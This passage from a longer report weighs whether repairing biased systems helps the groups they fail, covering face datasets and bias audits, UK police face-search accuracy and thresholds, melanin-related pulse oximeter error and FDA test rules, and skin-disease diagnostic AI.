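The smallest of the four collections may have posed the greatest risk to each person in it. Around 2013, Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and his colleagues built a face dataset from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people had recorded their transitions. Hormone therapy changes the face, and recognition software had trouble matching a person's later pictures with the earlier ones. Ricanek told James Vincent of The Verge in 2017 that he had been studying whether someone could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border. Vincent also spoke to a woman whose pictures had appeared in scientific papers without anyone contacting her.

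Ricanek said that he had shared only links to the videos and had stopped years earlier. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin later investigated the dataset for *Feeling Fixes* (2022) and found that copies of the videos had remained in an online folder without a password until 2021. People who had since deleted their videos, perhaps because they no longer wanted strangers to know they were trans, could not delete these copies.

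The software's failure could get a trans person stopped at a passport gate because they no longer looked like their photograph. It also offered some protection, since it kept a stranger from linking a woman's current face to pictures of her from before she transitioned. Repairing the software would fix the first problem but remove the protection, much as better data did in the mulching satire. A traveller could instead solve the passport problem by getting a new photograph, which would not make anyone else easier to trace.

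### Data collected only to measure bias

A developer who gives up on gathering training data may still want to know whom the system fails. Finding out takes less data, but the data can be more sensitive. Suppose a system serves 10,000 people, of whom 500 are gay, and it makes errors for 10% of the gay users and 2% of the others. The developer sees 240 errors, an overall rate of 2.4%. That rate doesn't reveal the gap, and the developer can't calculate a rate for each group without knowing who is gay. A few hundred labelled users would be enough to find a gap this large, whereas the earlier invented training example added thousands of people in each round.

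Andrus and Villeneuve add that whether asking, labelling or inferring is best depends on how the discrimination works. If a system treats people differently because of how they look, a labeller's impression of their race may be what an auditor needs, and a small, carefully labelled test set can provide it. But a labeller can't tell anyone's sexuality from a photograph. Companies most often use inference, because it is cheap and because the law in many fields forbids asking people but not inferring the answer.

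Inference works especially badly for small groups. In the same example, suppose software guesses each user's sexuality and is right 90% of the time for both gay and straight users. It correctly labels 450 of the 500 gay users, but it also labels 950 of the 9,500 straight users as gay.

| | True groups | Groups as inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People counted as gay | 500 | 1,400 |
| Error rate among them | 10% | 4.6% |
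| Error rate among everyone else | 2% | 2.0% |

The audit now finds a gap of 2.6 percentage points instead of 8. The company also holds a list that labels 1,400 people as gay, two thirds of whom are straight. Anyone who obtained the list could use it against everyone on it. Asking people directly avoids most of these mistakes, but it introduces a different error if those who decline to answer differ from those who agree, for example because they have more to fear.

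The list is an example of what Andrus and Villeneuve call a privacy risk. They also warn that people may be put in a category that doesn't fit them, or that an organisation may use their answers for something they never expected. Leaving out the sensitive question protects people only partly, because officials who want to deport people can infer immigration status from country of birth, language and contacts. Methods of checking fairness without linking answers to individuals existed when Andrus and Villeneuve wrote in 2022, but they were experimental and few organisations used them.

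Other risks affect the whole group, including members who never gave an answer. Organisations may expand surveillance in the name of fairness. The categories on a form can become the accepted definition of who belongs to the group. Whoever holds the data tends to decide what counts as unfair treatment, so people with a complaint may have to argue it in terms the company chose.

Going without such data can also harm people, as one of Andrus and Villeneuve's examples shows. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities failed to record patients' race, although the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had asked for it. This largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved. Companies can also have self-serving reasons for not collecting such data. A company that discovers discrimination in its product and has no plan to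 fix it may be easier to sue than one that never checked for it.

*Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and three colleagues, describes this difficulty and other dilemmas of auditing face software. Some of the six had worked on the gender classifier audits themselves. Auditors who want to represent a rare group well need more pictures of its members, and each picture takes some privacy from someone who is already easy to single out. To find a gap in accuracy between groups, auditors have to sort people into categories that may misdescribe some of them. Publishing the test images lets others check the result, but it exposes the people pictured and lets companies tune their products to the test. An audit of one task, such as guessing gender, may also prompt companies to fix only that task.

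These burdens were probably light for the people in the two gender classifier audits. They were members of parliament, with public roles and photos already on government websites. Using their portraits avoided burdening private citizens but made the test narrower, since few members of parliament are young or poor and their portraits are well lit.

### A benchmark made with consent

Sony AI has shown that collectors can treat people much better. *Fair Human-Centric Image Dataset for Ethical AI Benchmarking*, which Alice Xiang and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people agreed to the use of their images, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and received at least the local minimum wage. They can withdraw later, and Sony will then remove their images.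 The team also removed bystanders from the pictures.

Using FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found that some models did worse on people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced part of the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. A developer who knows this can look for varied hairstyles instead of collecting more women's faces indiscriminately.

All this made FHIBE expensive for its size. Sony had to pay the people pictured, the annotators and the reviewers, and prepare consent terms that would be valid in many countries. FHIBE has roughly five images per person, and about one hundredth as many images in total as Diversity in Faces.

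FHIBE's size limits what it can test. Fifty people from one country make only 1,225 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false match rate as low as the 1 in 24,000 that NIST found for young Polish men. FHIBE includes only adults, so developers can't use it to test how well an age check works on fifteen-year-olds. Its terms also forbid training models on it, with a narrow exception for work on reducing bias, so developers who use it to find a gap will mostly need other people's faces to close that gap.

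### What consent leaves in place

Careful collectors could have avoided the bad practices that caused much of the harm in these cases. Apple told Congress in 2017 that it had used more than a billion images to develop its own face recognition, some of them from studies with participants around the world. Honest recruiters could have paid dark-skinned volunteers in Atlanta a decent fee to be scanned. IBM could have asked people before measuring their faces, and a password would have protected the transition videos. None of this would have made the software less accurate, though it would have taken the companies time and money.

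Better practice protects people less from later reuse. When a person withdraws, the collector can delete the original picture, but copies that others have downloaded remain unless those users delete them. A model already trained on the picture doesn't change unless the developer retrains it. People also consent based on the uses they can foresee. Someone who gives a scan to improve phone unlocking can't judge how the same company, or a later owner of its data, might want to use the scan in ten years. Deletion dates and narrow licences reduce this risk if someone enforces them.

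Consent has even less effect on how others use the finished system. Even if all 38 people in the transition videos had given informed consent and been paid well, the resulting software would still make every other trans person easier to trace. If a few thousand Zimbabweans had sold CloudWalk images of their faces at a fair price, the police could still have used the improved cameras on the other 15 million or so. In the earlier formula, consent and pay lower R, the burden on contributors, but do not change s, the harm of being subject to the system.

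The same reasoning applies when the system is useful. A few thousand dark-skinned volunteers can make a feature work for millions of phone owners, including many who would never have agreed to a scan. If too few people volunteer, the feature won't work for those owners.

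## Would a more accurate police face search harm the affected group less?

A more accurate police face search should lead to fewer wrongful arrests per thousand searches, but that alone doesn't make the group it used to misidentify better off. Nabil Hassein and Alice Xiang both object to biased face recognition but disagree about whether being recognised badly protects people at all.

### Hidden, or mistaken for someone else

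*Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) rejects the usual remedy for software that fails on Black faces, which is to include more of them. Hassein, a software developer and political organiser in Brooklyn, argues that the people using this software on any large scale will mostly be those who oppress Black people, above all the police. No technology under police control, in Hassein's view, will benefit Black people or hold police to account. Software that recognises Black faces poorly leaves Black people partly hidden, which may give them some temporary advantage. Hassein concludes that they have no reason to support better recognition, and could instead demand a law against police use of facial recognition.

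This argument is strongest where a correct match is itself the harm. In 2015, Baltimore police used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man. More accurate software would only have exposed more of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly considers the technology too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

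The claim that police technology can't benefit Black people is harder to defend. They are also victims of crime, and police use face searches to look for suspects and identify missing people. Hassein wants to abolish police and prisons, so might not count an arrest as a benefit, but many victims would.

Xiang (2022), in *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”*, disputes the idea that poor recognition hides people. Xiang distinguishes being "unseen" by AI, for example because few people like you are in its training data, from being "mis-seen", as when it mistakes you for someone else. Face recognition has been less reliable on people of colour, but police have used it on them anyway. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case ended for lack of evidence. Xiang cites several such arrests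 of Black men in the United States.

Xiang's argument works best outside policing. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't protect that pedestrian's privacy in any useful sense. For police searches, wrongful arrests are a reason to improve the software only if police won't search so much more that the errors return, and if the extra correct matches won't do comparable damage. A ban would also have spared Parks, and Xiang accepts that a prohibition can resolve the tension where police are concerned. She and Hassein therefore disagree less about whether a ban would work than about what poor recognition does to people while police keep searching, as they do in the UK.

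### What the UK's laboratory measured

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. Forces run about 25,000 face searches on the database each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software returns the custody images that look most like it. A trained operator and an investigating officer must then check the result and look for other evidence.

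In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the version of Cognitec's software that searches this database. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting and extras agencies, and a test database of about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers it had included in the test database and 3,914 for volunteers it had left out. It counted a search for an absent volunteer as a false positive if the software returned anyone above the threshold.

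| Threshold | Present person found | False positives, Black | False positives, Asian | False positives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

Press reports and politicians have mostly quoted the gaps at a threshold of 0.80, where 55 of every thousand searches for an absent Black person returned a stranger. Nearly all of these were searches for women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The white rate is so low that it probably reflects a single false match, so the claim that the software errs "100 times" more often for one group than another is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, half of all searches for absent Black people return a stranger, even though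 the ratio between Black and white rates falls to about four, which might look fairer.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The three exceptions were a white woman and a Black woman whom it ranked second, and a Black man whose photograph it could not process. So Black people in the database were almost as easy to find as anyone else, and much easier to confuse with one another. This contradicts the idea that the software can't see Black people, at least in good photographs. Some of the protection Hassein describes may remain in dark or blurred footage, which the laboratory did not test.

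When police search for someone who is not in the database, a false positive harms the stranger whose custody image comes back, not the person in the submitted picture. The stranger is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as that person, so how often a group is harmed depends on whom police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory calculated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that police search for people in proportion to arrests. Black people would then be about 10% of those searched for and 25% of the strangers at the top of the results. For Asian people, the figures would be 8% and 31%. Black women were 37% of these strangers when searches covered all groups equally, but 9% when searches followed the arrest figures, because police arrest few Black women. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

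To balance its test database, the laboratory used about 30,000 images of Black women, a sixth of the total, although Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests it cites. The volunteers had consented to the use of their pictures, but the custody images came from police files. Police already held those images, so using them in the test probably added only a small burden.

The test's rates don't transfer directly to real searches. The national database has a different mix of people and is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so there are far more strangers the software could wrongly match. Police also submit worse pictures than those used in the test. The laboratory did not test how well officers reject false matches.

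### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the council's documents that it then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, since the share of searches returning a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change the following month.

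Hassein and Xiang would both have had reason to prefer the higher threshold. At 0.90 in the laboratory's test, the software returned no false matches for any group, and it missed 13% of the Black people who were present, compared with 9% of the white people. Raising the threshold therefore made Black people less likely to be mistaken for someone else and slightly more likely to be missed. It also required no new photographs. The council dropped the change because the forces wanted more leads, which supports Hassein's view that who controls the software matters more than how good it is.

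The forces may have had a good reason, though. At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Suppose all 3,500 included the right person. If the higher threshold had removed only 7% of correct matches, as a move from 0.80 to 0.90 did in the test, then fewer than 3,800 of the original 14,000 included the right person and over 10,000 returned only the wrong people. But real footage is worse than the test images and gives lower scores, so the higher threshold could have removed more correct matches. If it removed three quarters of them, all 14,000 searches could have included the right person. The council's figures are consistent with both possibilities, and only a count of leads that turned out to be right would show which is closer to the truth.

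The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds a person who is present in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap is large. A later figure also suggests a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate as counting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That share would be hard to explain if police had gone back to a setting where only 14% of searches returned one.

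*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. During that time, nobody outside the police and the Home Office could object to the reversal.

### A new algorithm and an old safeguard

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings where the laboratory found no significant variation between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released the old version in 2020 and has updated its algorithm several times since. Police could probably have reduced the bias earlier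 by installing newer software.

The phrase "no significant variation" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm returned false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and in none of those for white people, but with only 401 volunteers the laboratory could not call the variation in false positives statistically significant. So the old algorithm also had a setting with no significant variation in false positives, and police could choose between settings. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether forces would have to use the new algorithm only at its unbiased settings. It also asked whether the old algorithm was still in use outside a pilot.

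The Home Office planned operational tests of the new algorithm for early 2026. In November, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start rolling out the algorithm "from next year", so most UK searches probably still use the software with the known bias.

Until the change, the main protection is human review. The Home Office says trained officers check every match and nobody acts on the software's result alone. This should work, because a careful officer may see that two people the software matched look different, or find that the suspect was in another city at the time. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners,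 which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, told DIGIT that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published an inspection of these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists several failures in the human check. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Officers also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often.

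The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities because of false matches, including an Asian man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how many such arrests there had been and how the Home Office tracked them. The allegations remain unproven, and the letter does not identify which face recognition system police used in each case. But if they are true, the human check has already failed to prevent some wrongful arrests, and better training for officers might prevent more of them than better software would.

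### Ten times fewer errors, ten times more searches

The accounting formula from the start of this report shows what happens if accuracy and use grow together. Suppose police run 25,000 searches a month, 10,000 for people in the database and 15,000 for people who are not. The software finds 90% of the people who are in the database and returns a stranger in 10% of the searches for people who are not. A new version then cuts the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, and police search ten times as often.

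| Per month | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| False matches | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct matches | 9,000 | 90,000 |

The number of false matches hasn't changed, so whether the group is better or worse off depends almost entirely on how police use the 81,000 extra correct matches. The group probably gains if police use them to catch people who assault and rob its members, and probably loses if police use them against demonstrators or for offences so minor that an arrest does more damage than the offence did. More arrests also mean more custody images, so more people could be wrongly matched in later searches.

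Some of those people should not be in the database. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the images include many people whom police never charged. According to Computer Weekly, the biometrics commissioner estimated in February 2023 that police were probably holding several million images unlawfully, and in 2026 the inspectors still found images that forces should have deleted. Deleting their images would prevent false matches to these people, whichever algorithm police use.

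The example treats everyone alike, but an algorithm with equal error rates across racial groups could help Black people much more than the average. If it cut their false positive rate from 5.5% to the white rate of 0.04%, police would have to search for absent Black people almost 140 times as often to produce as many false matches as before. A tenfold increase in those searches would still produce about 93% fewer false matches. This is the best argument for the new algorithm, but it depends on a very imprecise estimate of the white rate and on police using a setting at which the gap between groups is that small.

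For the UK, the number of searches, the approximate size of the database and the error rates in a laboratory test are public, but the threshold that police use is not. The published figures also don't show what share of possible matches are correct, how many people police question or arrest after a false match, or how the searches divide by ethnicity and by offence. The public information is enough to estimate how often the software errs on good photographs, but not how much harm the errors do or whether the correct matches make up for it.

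### Does accuracy cause the growth?

The UK evidence is mixed on whether better software leads to searches that police would not otherwise have run.

Police face searches grew a great deal, and the police inspectorate encouraged more of them, while the biased algorithm was still in use. Forces ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports over 250,000 in 2024 alone, which would be about half of that total. It also reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the tool and to search the database before closing any investigation. The inspectorate later criticised how forces use it.

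On the other hand, the Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in 2023 partly to inform its investment decisions, alongside work to "significantly increase" searching. It also says results for the Idemia algorithm will inform a possible national service that would let officers photograph people in the street and check their identity by phone. England and Wales currently have no such service. If good test results help bring one about, the repair will have exposed people whom the old system would never have searched for.

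US immigration agents already have an app of this kind, called Mobile Fortify. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe how agents in Minnesota used it in 2026 to scan the faces of people they met and search several government databases. Agents didn't know at first who was an immigrant, so they scanned US citizens too. Gurmu and colleagues, who are advocates for Black migrants, argue that the government expanded face recognition even though it works less well on darker skin. As evidence of the lower accuracy they cite *Gender Shades*, but that study tested software that guesses gender, so it doesn't measure how often Mobile Fortify misidentifies people. Their account is better evidence that the use of face recognition can spread quickly for political reasons. Where that happens, poor accuracy doesn't stop agents from using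 the system on people, as Xiang argued. Making it more accurate still won't protect people who would be detained after a correct match.

A legal limit on searches could keep the benefit of better software without the growth. On 4 November 2026 the UK government said it would legislate for police face recognition. It promised to require independent testing for bias, and to set up an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to show that their use was proportionate, and could use the technology only when they believed wanted people might be in an area. That last condition suits live cameras that scan a crowd, but it is hard to apply to a search of stored photographs. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also says the law should support police in adopting new surveillance technologies,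 so the government does not intend the law only to restrict police.

In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a given use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

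## Who carries the burden of repairing medical AI?

More accurate police software can harm the people it matches correctly, but an accurate medical reading usually helps the patient. Exposure harm in medicine is therefore often negative, meaning that wider use of a repaired tool does good. The harder questions are who undergoes the testing and whether people like them ever get the repaired tool. Repairing the pulse oximeter, for example, requires lowering the oxygen in volunteers' blood.

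### How an oximeter overstates oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a sensor that clips onto a patient's finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Manufacturers fit its short formula to measurements from volunteers, much as developers fit a model to training data, although the device is not AI in the usual sense.

Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, explain how the error arises. The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger, and each heartbeat changes how much gets through. For each colour, the device divides this change by the average amount of light. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get a ratio, R, and converts R into a saturation:

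**estimated saturation = C₁ − C₂·R**

The manufacturer chooses the constants C₁ and C₂ by comparing R with the true saturation in volunteers' arterial blood.

The clip's LEDs emit a spread of wavelengths, and melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter ones. If it dimmed all the light equally, it would cancel out of the ratio R. Instead, the red light that gets past the melanin has a longer average wavelength, at which blood with and without oxygen is harder to tell apart. This lowers R and raises the oxygen estimate. Suppose a device uses the formula 110 − 25R. A patient with an R of 0.76 gets a reading of 91%, but if melanin lowers R to 0.70, the reading is 92.5%. In England's scheme for monitoring COVID patients at home, a reading of 92% or below meant going to the emergency department, so a patient with the higher reading would have stayed at home.

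### How large the error is in hospitals

Doctors have known about the problem for decades, but it drew wide attention after a 2020 study of nearly 50,000 paired measurements found that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen at rates of 11.4% for Black patients and 3.4% for white patients. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, later pooled 15 studies of 207,464 hospital patients and found a smaller gap, with missed low oxygen 67% more common among Black patients than white patients. Most of this evidence came from old hospital records, which gave patients' race but not their skin colour.

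Two recent studies measured skin colour directly. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises one of them, EquiOx, which studied 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. The oximeters usually read too low, by a median of 1.7 percentage points, and the difference between dark and light skin was only half a percentage point. But one reading in five was too high, which is the dangerous kind of error, and these readings were more common in patients with dark skin.

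A small average difference can still cause many missed cases. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeters from the English home scheme on 903 intensive care patients. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. The scheme did not tell patients to seek help if their reading was above 94%. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device.

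These ranges overlap, so a dark-skinned patient using the best device for dark skin was less likely to have a case missed than a light-skinned patient using the worst device for light skin. The National Health Service (NHS) could therefore protect patients by choosing more carefully among existing oximeters, though devices that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms. For any given device, false alarms were less common in patients with dark skin, and Martin and colleagues reject the view that oximeters work worse on dark skin in every respect.

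### Lowering volunteers' oxygen on purpose

Testing an oximeter at low saturations requires people whose saturation is low. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* (Browne, Bernstein and Bickler, 2025) describes how a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, does this with healthy volunteers. Staff numb the volunteer's wrist and put a thin tube into the artery. The volunteer then breathes a mixture with less oxygen than normal air, which an anaesthetist adjusts until saturation settles at each of ten levels between 100% and 70%. Doctors most often treat anything below 90% as low. At each level, staff draw two samples of arterial blood and compare them with the device's readings.

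The volunteers received $200 for a session in which the tube could stay in for up to 40 minutes, and the anaesthetist stopped if they reported discomfort. None of the 24 volunteers had an adverse event, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because a complication that affects one person in ten could fail to appear in a group that small.

Scarcity can increase the pressure on the few dark-skinned volunteers who take part. *Agreement of somatic and renal near-infrared spectroscopy with reference blood samples* reports a more invasive test of a related device, which also required tubes in the veins. The researchers stopped three volunteers' sessions early because their blood pressure had fallen by more than 30%. All three had dark skin, so the team kept their incomplete data. It also got permission from its ethics committee to recruit another dark-skinned volunteer. Three people are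 too few to suggest that dark-skinned volunteers tolerate low oxygen less well, but the study would have depended less on each dark-skinned volunteer if it had included more from the start.

Hospital patients can supply some of the evidence with much less burden on them. Martin and colleagues put the study oximeters on patients just before staff took routine blood samples from tubes already in place. Doctors did not use the study readings to decide on treatment. The researchers also held workshops and focus groups with Black and South Asian communities, partly to learn how patients and relatives would feel about being approached for a study of skin tone.

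Doctors treat patients whose oxygen falls, so only 16% of the blood samples showed a saturation of 92% or below. Laboratories can produce low readings on demand, but their healthy volunteers are easier to measure. In the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025), Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, says that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the volunteers in validation studies.

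### From two dark-skinned volunteers to thirty-eight

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews oximeters before companies can sell them for medical use. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, it recommended far larger tests than in its 2013 guidance.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Darker-skinned volunteers | 2 or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
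| Paired readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Limit on overall error | 3% | 3% |
| Limit on the difference between skin tones | None | 1.5 points above 85% saturation, 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

The draft uses the ten-shade Monk scale to sort volunteers into groups of shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Each group must make up at least a quarter of the volunteers and be at least 40% men and at least 40% women. An instrument also measures each volunteer's skin tone, and at least half of the darkest group must fall below a set value. Without that rule, a company could fill the darkest group with people at its lighter end.

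Under the draft, a test of 150 people needs at least 38 from the group with the darkest skin, whereas two could be enough under the old guidance. Two people are too few to estimate a group's average error reliably. If individuals' average errors typically differ by 1.5 points, the average of two people will often miss the group's true average by a point, while the average of 38 will usually be within half a point.

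Overall error also hides differences between groups. The FDA's measure combines the average error with the spread of errors around it:

**overall error = √(average error² + spread²)**

Suppose the spread is 2.5 points for everyone, and the device is right on average for light skin but reads 1.5 points too high on average for dark skin. The overall error is 2.5 for light skin and √(1.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.9, for dark skin. Both figures are within the 3% limit, so the old test would have missed the problem. The draft's separate limit on the difference between skin tones could reveal it, but Martin and colleagues think that limit may be too loose. The largest difference they found among their five devices was 1.5 points, and differences of that size came with large gaps in missed cases.

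The larger test is probably worth its burden. If a session does one unit of harm to each of 150 volunteers and a missed case of low oxygen does fifty, a better device resulting from the test offsets this harm once it prevents three missed cases. The draft also spreads the burden across all skin tones, which partly answers Cooper and Abrams' objection to collecting extra data only from the disadvantaged group. In the past, light-skinned people supplied most of the data, so they took most of the risk and got a device that suited them. Benner and colleagues estimate that they usually make up about 85% of the people on whom companies calibrate oximeters.

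Companies can reduce the number of sessions. The draft lets them test similar sensors as a group, and they may not need a new study after a change that affects neither the light path nor the calculation. They can't replace volunteers with finger simulators, because the FDA considers them unsuitable for checking the accuracy of saturation readings.

*Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in March 2025 that commenters had asked the FDA to justify the larger sample and to bring the guidance closer to an international standard then in preparation. The standards body has since published that standard, but the FDA's guidance is still a draft. In October 2026, the agency put finalising the oximeter guidance in the second tier of its priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

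### More volunteers or a better light

Testing dark-skinned volunteers reveals the error, but Benner and colleagues argue that recalibrating on more of them would not remove it. With one formula for everyone, calibrating the device for dark skin would make it read too low on light skin and raise more false alarms for light-skinned patients. The remedy is a better sensor, as with the badly exposed photographs discussed earlier.

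They propose using light of a single wavelength, because melanin could then dim the light but not shift its average wavelength. In their model, the risk of missed low oxygen falls from 5.4% to 0.9% for Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% for white patients, who would also benefit because their skin contains melanin too. These figures are optimistic because the researchers drew a straight line through two group averages, extended it to skin with no melanin, and assumed that single-wavelength light would perform that well on everyone. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* provides some experimental support. In this pilot study, a prototype's readings hardly differed between people with dark and light skin. The FDA has not approved the prototype for clinical use.

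Companies have improved their devices without waiting for the final guidance. Medtronic announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared an oximeter with new signal processing, which the company had tested across the full range of skin tones. In July, Philips got clearance for a sensor with improved optics. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports company figures of 1.6% overall error and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. These figures are promising, but they don't include how often the sensor misses low oxygen in each group, and Martin and colleagues found that similar overall accuracy can conceal large differences in missed cases.

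### Photographs of skin disease

Software that diagnoses skin disease from photographs is much more like the systems in earlier sections, because it learns from examples, and those examples have mostly shown light skin. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues at Stanford published Diverse Dermatology Images, a benchmark of 656 photographs of skin growths and other conditions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They tested three existing algorithms on it, and one of these, DeepDerm, caught 69% of the malignant cases on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest.

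When the researchers trained the algorithms further on some of the new images, the gap between light and dark skin closed, at least for photographs from the same clinics. In the same study, dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also did worse on dark skin. Developers often use dermatologists' opinions as labels in training data, so a developer who collects more photographs of dark skin may also collect more wrong labels. Avoiding that requires a biopsy, which burdens a patient more than a photograph does unless a doctor already needs one.

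Google and Stanford tried a gentler way to collect images for their Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a dataset released in 2024 with more than 10,000 photographs from about 5,000 contributions. Advertisements next to search results invited American adults to photograph a skin problem and donate the pictures. Contributors gave informed consent for their pictures to be used in an open research dataset. But an advertisement reaches whoever happens to search, so a collector who needs more photographs of the darkest skin still has to look for people who have it.

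A better diagnostic tool can help all patients and still widen the gap between them. In 2024 Matthew Groh and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, dermatologists were right 38% of the time and general doctors 19%, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The team had designed an algorithm to work equally well on all skin tones, and its suggestions improved both groups' accuracy by more than a third. Among general doctors, however, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin grew. Withdrawing the tool would narrow that gap, but only by making diagnoses less accurate on both light and dark skin.

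### Health data poverty

The argument for collecting more data is that some people can't benefit from a discovery or innovation because too little data represents them. Hussein Ibrahim and colleagues named this problem *health data poverty* in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A skin tool developed without images of dark skin may miss a dark-skinned patient's cancer, or a cautious regulator may approve the tool only for light skin. In either case, not collecting data from people with dark skin spares them the burden of collection but also denies them the benefit.

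Medical AI is the strongest case for repairing a system even when the repair expands the harm it causes. Hassein's argument that poor recognition offers some cover doesn't apply here, because a cancer is just as dangerous when software misses it. Patients may still have reasons to keep their records private, particularly where an insurer or the police could get them. Those reasons support controlling who sees the data and what they do with it, but they don't make a missed diagnosis any better for the patient.

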